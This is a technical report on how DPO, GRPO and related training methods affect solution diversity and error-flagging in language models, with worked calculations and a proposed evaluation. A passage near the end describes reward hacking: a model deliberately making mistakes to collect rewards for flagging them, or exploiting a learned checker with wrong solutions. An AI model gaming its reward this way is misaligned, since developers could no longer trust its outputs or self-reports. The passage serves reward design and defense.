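After training on verdict pairs, the model told right answers from wrong ones about as well as before but flagged half as many answers. It had become more likely to answer PASS. Nikazad and Ramanujan call it a better-calibrated verifier because of its low false-alarm rate, but that description is less accurate. The change can be useful, since 68% of its flags were on wrong answers, compared with 51% before training, but the model also missed more errors.

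After training on solution pairs, d′ fell by 0.43, with a standard error of about 0.28. This suggests some loss of discrimination, but chance could explain it. The evidence that both kinds of training made the model less willing to flag answers is stronger than the evidence that either made it worse at recognising errors.

Each model also judged a different set of errors, and DPO may remove the easy mistakes first and leave those that are harder to detect. The model trained on solution pairs made 12 fewer errors. If the original model had flagged all 12 and no new errors appeared, it would have flagged 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%. This would explain only 8 of the 23 points. The change in errors could explain more if the trained model also made new, subtler mistakes. It is a weaker explanation for the verdict-trained model, whose accuracy hardly changed.

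The design of the verification prompt suggests another explanation. The prompt shows the problem and the final answer but not the solution, so the model has no reasoning to inspect and may in effect solve the problem again. It would then notice an error when its second attempt gives a different answer. If DPO makes a model's attempts more alike, the model will repeat the same mistake more often and accept the wrong answer. It will also contradict its right answers less often, so acknowledgements and false alarms would both fall, as they did here. If this is what happened, the loss of reasoning diversity and the loss of error detection are partly the same effect.

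A technical fault might explain the high starting loss, and it would have affected both runs, which is another reason to doubt the results. All the results come from one model on one benchmark, with a single training run for each kind of pair.

### Why verdict training can produce overconfidence

The increase in PASS verdicts may have a simple cause. If the candidate answers in the verdict pairs are right about as often as the model's answers in general, PASS is the correct verdict in five pairs out of six. A model can then learn to favour PASS without learning to check. Nikazad and Ramanujan sampled for wrong solutions, which should have made the mix of right and wrong answers more even, but they do not report the proportions.

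DPO also amplifies any such imbalance. Suppose that 70% of the answers to some type of problem are right and the model cannot tell which. SFT on the correct verdicts would, at its optimum, make the model answer PASS 70% of the time. Verdict pairs prefer PASS to FAIL 70% of the time, so DPO's optimum satisfies

σ(β × gap) = 0.7, which gives gap = log(0.7/0.3)/β.

At β = 0.1, the gap is 8.5 nats. If the reference model gave the two verdicts equal probability, the trained model answers PASS 99.98% of the time, so it flags almost none of the wrong answers. The SFT model flags 30% of both the wrong answers and the right ones. Neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones within this group, but DPO has turned a modest expectation that an answer is right into near certainty. A smaller β makes the effect stronger.

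*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives a similar explanation in more general terms. SFT fits the probabilities of the outputs themselves, while DPO fits the probability that one output is preferred to another. A policy can get the preferences right while its output probabilities are far too extreme.

Xie and colleagues compared SFT, GRPO and DPO on Qwen3-4B, using the same training data for all three, including questions about whether an answer was correct. For maths and open questions, they measured confidence by asking the model "Is this answer correct?" and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. AUROC here is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. Across seven benchmarks, SFT raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034. They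 report that GRPO and DPO made the confidence scores less reliable.

This result, from a different model and a different kind of test, supports the finding that DPO can make a model overconfident. GRPO had a similar effect, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to DPO. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so part of SFT's improvement came from correcting overconfidence the model already had.

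### Pairs that reward the check itself

DPO can encourage checking when the preference pairs contrast correcting an error with ignoring it, a comparison that pairs of whole solutions lack. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* supplies this comparison with a method called Self-Fix Step-DPO. The method first trains on single steps, with a correct next step chosen over a wrong one. A second stage puts the wrong step into the prompt. The chosen continuation flags the error and gives the correct step, while the rejected one continues without acknowledging the error. Because the wrong step is part of the prompt, this stage doesn't directly train the model to write it.

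The second stage used 8,416 pairs, built from an existing dataset without using a stronger model. The experiments compared the full method with step-level DPO alone on seven open models. The full method was more accurate in 11 of 14 comparisons on GSM8K and MATH, though most of the gains were small. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 55.7% on MATH before training, 57.1% after step-level DPO and 58.6% after the full method. The correction stage also adds four epochs of training, which may account for some of the difference.

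Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a model corrects itself better. The paper reports that the trained models corrected themselves more often and more effectively, but it identifies corrections by searching for phrases from the training pairs. A model could learn to use these phrases more often without finding more errors, so measuring the effect also requires counting false corrections.

In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), Ganguly, Chen and colleagues rewarded checks by an external program. They trained Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to translate problems into formal constraints and send them to Z3, a solver that determines whether the constraints can all hold at once. In the car-park problem, a model could give Z3 the two equations and the statement that the number of cars is not 8. Z3 would find a contradiction, which proves that the answer is 8.

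After SFT on successful attempts, the model was trained with DPO on pairs of complete attempts. Every chosen attempt reached the right answer and included a substantial Z3 check. The rejected attempts either failed in some way or reached the right answer with little formal support. The evaluation covered 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts per problem.

An attempt counts as *verified-correct* if its final answer is right, at least one of its Z3 programs returns a result, at least one contains a quarter or more of the terms in the problem, and at least one is non-trivial. The table shows the change from the SFT model to the DPO model in percentage points.

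| Model size | Accuracy | Verified-correct rate | Verified-correct with a contradiction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | +0.5 | +5.0 | +1.3 |
| 9B | +0.6 | +3.6 | +2.6 |
| 27B | +0.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 |

DPO increased the share of supported answers, meaning those with a proper check behind them, much more than the share of right ones. It also reduced the number of Z3 calls, from an average of 2.78 per attempt to 2.52 for the 4B model. The labels depended on the check as well as the answer, so this is good evidence that DPO can reward checking.

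But Z3 does the checking in these experiments. The model has to write the constraints and interpret the result, which differs from noticing a mistake unaided. A verified-correct attempt can also contain a faulty translation, because the test for relevant terms only looks for matching words. For example, a program can mention cars and wheels but state the wrong relation between them, and Z3 will then correctly solve the misstated problem.

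The gain may not be specific to DPO either. Ganguly and colleagues also trained a version of the 4B model with more SFT instead of DPO, using the same training compute, and tested both versions on five hard benchmarks. All four attempts were right on 44.0% of problems after more SFT and 43.9% after DPO. Average accuracy was 59.1% after more SFT and 60.3% after DPO. They do not report the verified-correct rate for this control, so it is unclear how much of the increase more SFT would have produced.

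### Testing error detection on a fixed set of answers

In a fair test, every model judges the same answers, including enough wrong ones to measure a change. This procedure compares the SFT checkpoint, the DPO model trained from it, and the diversity test's control model, which had extra SFT on the chosen responses.

The proposed test starts with 400 problems that have checkable answers, are not in the training data, and are neither very easy nor nearly impossible for the SFT checkpoint. Each problem has one right and one wrong solution, so a model can't do well merely by flagging answers to hard problems. Both solutions come from the SFT checkpoint for half of the problems and from the DPO model for the other half, in case a model more readily accepts text that resembles its own. Someone should read a sample of the right solutions and replace any that reach the answer through invalid steps.

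Evaluators can ask the model about each solution in two ways. The quick way, from Xie and colleagues, is to ask "Is this answer correct?" and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The slower way is to let the model write out a check and finish with a verdict, using the same temperature and length limit for every model. Missing verdicts need a separate count, because treating them as PASS or FAIL would distort the rates. It also helps to repeat the quick test with the question "Is this answer wrong?" If a model favours "Yes" both times, its responses reflect a bias towards that word rather than an assessment of the answer.

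An evaluator can run the written check twice, once with the full solution visible and once with only the final answer. If the DPO model does worse only when the solution is hidden, it may be repeating its own mistakes when it solves the problem again. If it does worse in both cases, it has also become less likely to flag errors in visible reasoning.

Results for the written verdicts should include the acknowledgement rate, the false-alarm rate and d′. With 400 right and 400 wrong answers, and rates like those in the GSM8K study, the standard error of a difference in d′ between two models is about 0.15, roughly half that for the comparison by Nikazad and Ramanujan. If a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, d′ is infinite, and the usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of flagged answers and 1 to the total.

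The evaluation should report AUROC for the "Yes" probabilities, because AUROC doesn't depend on a particular cut-off. It should then use a separate set of problems to choose a cut-off for each model at which that model flags 10% of right answers, and compare how many wrong answers each model flags in the main test. If the DPO model catches as many errors as the SFT checkpoint at these cut-offs, it has become less willing to flag answers but can still tell right ones from wrong ones, and a different cut-off solves the problem without more training. If it catches fewer, DPO has made it worse at telling them apart. Comparing the DPO model with the control then helps show whether the DPO loss or the chosen responses caused the change.

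Judging an answer on request is different from checking for errors while solving a problem, so the second skill needs its own test. An evaluator can take 200 correct solutions, cut each one off after an intermediate result, and change that result to a wrong value. Each model then continues from the altered text, and the evaluator records how often the model points out the error and how often it reaches the right answer. Repeating this with 200 unaltered openings shows how often the model "corrects" a step that was already right. At a detection rate of 30%, the standard error for one model is about three percentage points.

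In the final test, each model answers ordinary test questions and judges its own answers. The results show what users will encounter, but they don't allow a fair comparison of discrimination because each model makes different errors. The most useful figure is the number of wrong answers the model fails to flag per 100 questions, reported alongside accuracy and the number of false alarms. As in the diversity test, everything should be repeated on DPO models trained with two more random seeds.

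## Ways to add diversity and self-checking

A team that wants a model to solve problems in more ways or catch more of its errors can change the preference pairs, the loss or the number of training rounds, or replace the method. New pairs are the smallest change because the training code stays the same.

### Choosing rare solutions

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed DivPO, a rule for selecting preference pairs, in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. For each prompt, the model writes many responses and a reward model scores them. DivPO pairs the most unusual response near the top of the score range, as the chosen one, with the most typical response near the bottom, as the rejected one. Ordinary selection pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. A setting, ρ, determines how much of the score range counts as near the top or bottom. A response can count as unusual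 because the model gives it a low probability, because it uses uncommon words, or because another language model picks it out.

If a program checks the answers, the top group would be all the correct solutions. Suppose eight samples for the car-park problem include four correct solutions by algebra, one by swapping, and three that wrongly report 12 cars. Picking a correct solution at random gives algebra 80% of the time, while DivPO would pick swapping if its measure of rarity works. DivPO would also reject the most common mistake, the kind that does the most harm in a majority vote.

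In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 people with each model and divided the number of distinct values by the number of valid outputs. In the online runs, the model kept generating new pairs during training.

| Training | Distinct values | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
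| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Offline DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The gain requires more sampling but no new loss. For a second task, listing keywords for a story, the team generated 100 responses to each of 5,000 prompts. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's keywords were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but their reward score was 6.4% lower.

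None of these tasks has a solution that can go wrong halfway through. In mathematics, a rare correct answer may come from invalid steps that happen to cancel out, and DivPO would favour it because it is rare. If rarity is measured by a response's total log-probability, DivPO also favours long solutions, so a team should divide that by length and read a sample of the chosen responses. DivPO also adds no incentive for the model to check its work.

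### Pairs that differ at one step

Step-level DPO, or Step-DPO, compares two continuations of the same correct opening. In the car-park problem, the opening might end with "m = 12". The chosen next step is "so there are 20 − 12 = 8 cars", and the rejected one is "so there are 12 cars". The correct algebra is part of the prompt, so the loss doesn't lower its probability, whereas ordinary DPO can.

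The extra work is finding the first wrong step. A team can use a stronger model to look for it, or sample continuations from each step and see where the success rate drops. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 in total.

The gains in the Self-Fix Step-DPO experiments were modest. Step-level pairs alone raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH by 1.4 points. Plain step-level pairs train a model to avoid mistakes, so they may not help it notice one it has already made. They also don't teach a second solution method unless the pairs include opening steps that use it.

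### Changing the weight on entropy

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different responses. The KL penalty in RLHF contains an entropy term:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref over the policy's responses. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, multiplied the first term by a new coefficient, α. The best policy then becomes

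π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1/α) × exp( r(x, y)/(αβ) ),

and the implicit reward in the loss becomes αβ log π_θ(y|x) − β log π_ref(y|x). Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO. A value above 1 flattens the reference model's preferences, and a value below 1 sharpens them.

The new loss needs no extra computation, but it gives the team another setting to tune. The usual check that the loss starts at 0.693 also no longer works. For example, with α = 1.1 and β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.97 if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, at one nat per token.

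Omura and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with three random seeds per setting. Most of the benefit came from reducing entropy by setting α below 1. On HumanEval, accuracy rose from 28.8% with ordinary DPO to 30.7% with α = 0.95. On GSM8K, it rose from 26.4% to 28.8% with α = 0.9, but the standard deviation between seeds was about two points, so that gain could be due to chance. Raising α to 1.1 increased output entropy from 1.32 to 1.48, but this helped on HumanEval only when the model had more than 100 attempts at each problem.

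*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same change under another name. It adds an entropy bonus to the RLHF objective and applies the resulting loss, EntroPO, to models that fix software bugs over many actions. Its settings are equivalent to β = 0.1 and α = 1.1.

They prove that when two correct responses have equal rewards, the rarer one gains proportionally more probability. At their settings this effect is small, as the car-park example shows if each route is again a single response:

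| | Algebra | Swapping | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Best policy, ordinary DPO | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Best policy, α = 1.1 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The ratio of algebra to swapping falls from 5 to 4.3. Wrong answers also become a little more likely, because the flattening doesn't depend on the reward. The formula doesn't support Yu and colleagues' claim that their objective promotes diversity specifically among correct solutions.

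Entropy also does not distinguish a new route from a new wording. Suppose algebra's 50% is split equally among ten wordings, while swapping has only one. Each algebra wording is then less likely than the swapping solution, so setting α = 1.1 raises the ratio of algebra to swapping from 5 to 5.3.

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fixed 43.8% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified after SFT and 49.8% after EntroPO. Sampling 16 attempts and using tests, a learned verifier and a rule about length to select one raised the EntroPO result to 57.7%. In the paper's plots, EntroPO beats ordinary DPO adapted to many turns, and its lead grows with the number of attempts.

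It is less clear how much of this comes from different strategies. Yu and colleagues compared attempts using a model's internal vector at each attempt's last token. The average similarity was 0.86 for EntroPO and 0.91 for ordinary multi-turn DPO, but this measure may reflect wording as well as strategy. The selection rule also favors the longest attempt on SWE-bench Verified but the shortest on SWE-bench Lite, where choosing the longest would have lowered a related model's score from 49.2% to 47.3%. A team with a new set of problems wouldn't know in advance which rule to use.

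Raising the temperature was no substitute in this setting. KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad, began to perform worse above a temperature of 0.9. The agents trained by Ko and colleagues had recovered strategies at 1.5 with almost no loss of success, but their tasks were much simpler than repairing software.

### Comparing groups of solutions

*DGPO* (2026) describes a loss that compares two groups of solutions instead of two single responses. For each of 817 maths problems, DeepSeek V3 wrote a reverse version in which a known quantity becomes the unknown. For example, a problem that asks for the mean of all three-digit palindromes becomes one that gives the mean and asks for their sum. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then wrote three solutions to each version.

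For each problem, the preferred group contains the three solutions to that problem, and the other group contains the three solutions to its reverse version. The loss uses no reference model. It combines the length-normalised log-probabilities within each group and widens the gap between the groups. A small added network estimates how well each solution matches the question and adjusts that solution's weight.

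Including three chosen solutions puts alternative routes in the training data, but the loss doesn't weight them equally. Suppose two valid solutions have average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.0 per token. If the added network scores them equally, the likelier one gets about 65% of the upward push. The loss can therefore fall even if training mostly strengthens a route that was already more likely.

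The contrast also has little to do with finding errors. The solutions in the other group are meant to be correct answers to a different question, so a model can often tell the groups apart by checking which quantity a solution calculates.

The paper nevertheless gives one example in which DGPO succeeds at a final check and ordinary DPO fails. The task is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. In ordinary numbers, these are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since

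9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 must divide 56. The divisors of 56 are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 14, 28 and 56. Because b is above 9, b + 7 must be above 16, which leaves 28 and 56. The bases are 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

The DGPO model follows this route to the end. The DPO model finds the condition and lists the divisors correctly, but keeps 16, 25 and 36 as candidate bases. Substituting any of them would have shown the mistake. In base 16, the two numbers are 23 and 151, and 23 doesn't divide 151. The untrained model also keeps invalid bases and answers 275.

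The developers added this example during peer review, and one example can't show how often either model makes such a mistake. DGPO training also cut sequences off at 1,000 tokens, although the SFT stage before it had allowed 11,000 to fit full reasoning traces. Many solutions probably lost their endings, where a final check would usually come.

A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 23.1% across five benchmarks after SFT. Further training with DPO lowered the average to 20.4%, while further training with DGPO instead raised it to 25.3%. DPO's drop may be due to unsuitable preference pairs or settings. Part of DGPO's gain over SFT comes from only two more correct answers out of 30 on AIME 2025, and the score on that test had a standard deviation of 11 points across three DGPO runs from the base model. *DGPO* reports only accuracy, so it doesn't establish that the method preserves reasoning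 diversity.

Training took one to four hours on four GPUs, but a team also needs strong models to write and check six solutions for each pair of problems.

### Repeating DPO with fresh samples

Unlike these changes, iterative DPO gives the model new mistakes to learn from after training begins. It samples from the current model, labels the samples, runs DPO and repeats. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran six such rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about 8,000 maths problems and pairing correct solutions with wrong ones.

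They compared the result with models that other teams had trained from the same base model using reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on all five maths benchmarks and on the four other than AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The GPU-hours are calculated from the reported hardware and running times.

| Model | Five benchmarks | Without AMC23 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
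| Before training | 32.0 | 30.6 | |
| Six rounds of DPO | 48.2 | 43.4 | 72–84 (A800) |
| GRPO | 43.7 | 40.9 | not given |
| SimpleRL-Zero (PPO) | 46.9 | 43.6 | 1,152 (H100) |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (PPO) | 48.7 | 46.4 | not given |
| PURE-VR | 47.7 | 44.6 | 192 (A100) |

Iterative DPO came close to reinforcement learning with much less computation. The claim of equal performance depends heavily on AMC23, where the DPO model solved 27 problems and SimpleRL-Zoo solved 23. On MATH-500, the DPO model scored 74.8%, while the reinforcement learning models in the table scored between 76.2% and 80.4%. The reported DPO model was also the best of seven rounds on these same benchmarks, and the seventh round lowered the average to 47.6.

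Tu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 in the fourth round and to 1.2 in the sixth, because progress had nearly stopped. After six rounds, this run averaged 48.2, compared with 46.2 for one that stayed at 0.7. More varied samples could plausibly explain the difference, but the team didn't count solution routes.

Some of their other results suggest that DPO mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. After a single round on the general Qwen2.5-7B model, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.2% to 74.2% with one answer per problem. Accuracy with a majority vote over eight samples rose less, from 74.6% to 78.2%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight samples barely changed, from 87.8% to 87.6%.

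The starting model matters too. The same procedure hardly helped Llama-3.1-8B, whose average over four benchmarks rose from 25.4 to at most 26.5.

Tu and colleagues observed self-correction phrases such as "Let's re-evaluate" but did not test whether the model found more errors. They counted uses of the word "Let's", which rose from 1.52 per response before training to 2.20 after. However, the word can also begin an ordinary step, as in "Let's solve for c". The count fell to 1.14 in PURE-VR's responses, although its accuracy was about the same as the DPO model's. The base model already wrote self-correction phrases, and the team concludes that DPO strengthened an existing behavior instead of creating a new ability.

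They did train a separate error checker in another experiment, a process reward model that scores each step of a solution. They retrained it every round on about 7,500 solutions labelled by DeepSeek-V3. After three rounds, using its scores to weight a vote over 64 samples gave 82.6% on MATH-500, against 81.0% for a plain majority vote.

The checker's reported score on a test of finding wrong steps also rose, from 73.6 to 80.0, but this score is hard to interpret. It combines a figure for wrong solutions with one for correct solutions, and the paper calls both F1 scores (a standard measure of classification). For the initial checker on GSM8K, the two figures are 37 and 98. The numbers of wrong and correct solutions are nearly equal, so the paper's formula can't produce that combination.

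### Why GRPO can also lose a second route

GRPO with verifiable rewards can reward a route that no preference dataset contains, but a reward for correctness gives no credit for being different.

The same eight car-park samples include four correct solutions by algebra, one by swapping and three wrong answers. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct solution gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29. Algebra appears four times and swapping once, so algebra receives four times as much total push.

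In a simplified calculation of this effect, algebra, swapping and the wrong answer each have one adjustable score, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and training has no KL penalty. Algebra starts out five times as common as swapping. It is about 11 times as common when accuracy reaches 90%, and about 33 times as common at 99%. Once all eight samples in a group are correct, every advantage is zero, so the group produces no update that could make swapping more common again.

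A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's, but it also limits the gain in accuracy. The alternative is to change the reward. DRA-GRPO does this by giving more credit to solutions that differ from the rest of their group. A simple version would divide one point among all the correct solutions that use the same route. Each algebra solution above would earn 0.25 and the swapping solution would earn 1. The mean reward would be 0.25, so the swapping solution would get an advantage of +2.4, each algebra solution 0 and each wrong answer −0.8.

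In this group, algebra is not directly reinforced even though it is correct, so fully dividing the reward may slow learning. A milder discount for repeated routes would avoid that. Both versions depend on recognising when two solutions use the same route. If the program compares word choice or embeddings, the model can earn the bonus by rewording its algebra. Comparing every pair among eight solutions takes 28 comparisons per group, which requires little compute with embeddings but a lot if a language model reads each pair.

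### DPO before reinforcement learning

DPO can also prepare a model for GRPO, as it does in the Olmo 3 pipeline, by making more groups contain both correct and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about 34% of groups of eight answers are mixed. If DPO first raises the success rate to 20%, about 83% are.

The benefit disappears on easier problems. Raising the success rate from 60% to 90% lowers the share of mixed groups from 98% to 57%, so the team should replace those problems with harder ones before starting GRPO. DPO may also make a useful route too rare for GRPO to find. If a route's share of samples falls from 10% to 1%, it appears in 8% of groups of eight, down from 57%. Counting routes before and after DPO would show whether this has happened before reinforcement learning starts.

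Tu and colleagues still think reinforcement learning is useful after their own results. They say DPO lacks exploration and the potential to keep improving in long training runs.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning can reward self-verification directly. After each solution, the model writes a check and a verdict, and a program compares the verdict with the true result. A 200-token check on a 500-token solution adds 40% to the text the model generates.

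The obvious reward, one point for each correct verdict, gives a model little incentive to check its answers. Before DPO, the Llama model tested by Nikazad and Ramanujan gave the right verdict on 292 of its 350 answers, and it would have been right on 291 if it had answered PASS every time.

To correct this, a team might give wrong answers and right answers half the total weight each. A correct verdict is then worth about 3.0 points on a wrong answer and about 0.6 on a right one. But if the model also earns one point for solving the problem, a right answer marked PASS earns 1.6 points in total, while an obvious mistake marked FAIL earns 3.0. The model can then earn more by making mistakes on purpose and reporting them.

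This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. Having the model judge a fixed set of answers prevents this version, because the model can't make those answers easier to judge. Another option is to apply the reward for the verdict only to the tokens of the check, so that it doesn't train the solution. Both methods still require a balanced mix of right and wrong answers.

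A learned checker creates another opening for reward hacking, because a policy can find wrong solutions that the checker scores highly. Tu and colleagues guarded against this in their single-round experiment by using such solutions as the rejected responses in preference pairs. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.0 over four benchmarks with these pairs and 62.8 without them.

Even a well-designed verdict reward doesn't ensure that the model will check its work when nobody asks for a verdict, so the test with inserted errors is still necessary.

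### Choosing a method

A higher sampling temperature and a different cut-off for flagging answers are worth testing before any training, because neither changes the model. The table lists what to try next for each goal.

| Goal | Automatic checker available? | Compute | What to try | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover routes that have become rare | Yes | Sampling only | A higher temperature | Count routes among equal numbers of correct solutions |
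| Keep rare routes during training | Yes | One DPO run and extra sampling | DivPO pairs, with a rare valid solution chosen over a common mistake | Count routes, and compare pass@16 |
| Make open-ended writing more varied | No | One DPO run and extra sampling | DivPO with a reward model | Compare meaning as well as wording, and have people rate quality |
| Solve more tasks with many attempts each | Yes, including in use | One DPO run and many samples per task | The entropy-controlled loss with α = 1.1 | Compare with α = 1 at the same number of attempts |
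| Get more first answers right | Yes | One GPU for about three days | Several rounds of DPO with fresh pairs | Compare accuracy and pass@8 |
| Correct mistakes during a solution | Yes, or labels for each step | One or two DPO runs | Pairs that prefer correcting a wrong step to ignoring it | Insert errors, and count false corrections |
| Flag wrong final answers | Yes | Scoring, then one SFT run if needed | A new cut-off, then SFT on a balanced set of verdicts | Compare errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
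| Flag wrong final answers | No | Scoring and human labels | A few hundred human-checked answers to set the cut-off | Use a separate set of human-checked answers |
| Find routes that are missing from the data | Yes | Often hundreds of GPU-hours | GRPO with a reward for varied solutions, after DPO if successes are rare | Count routes before and after each stage |
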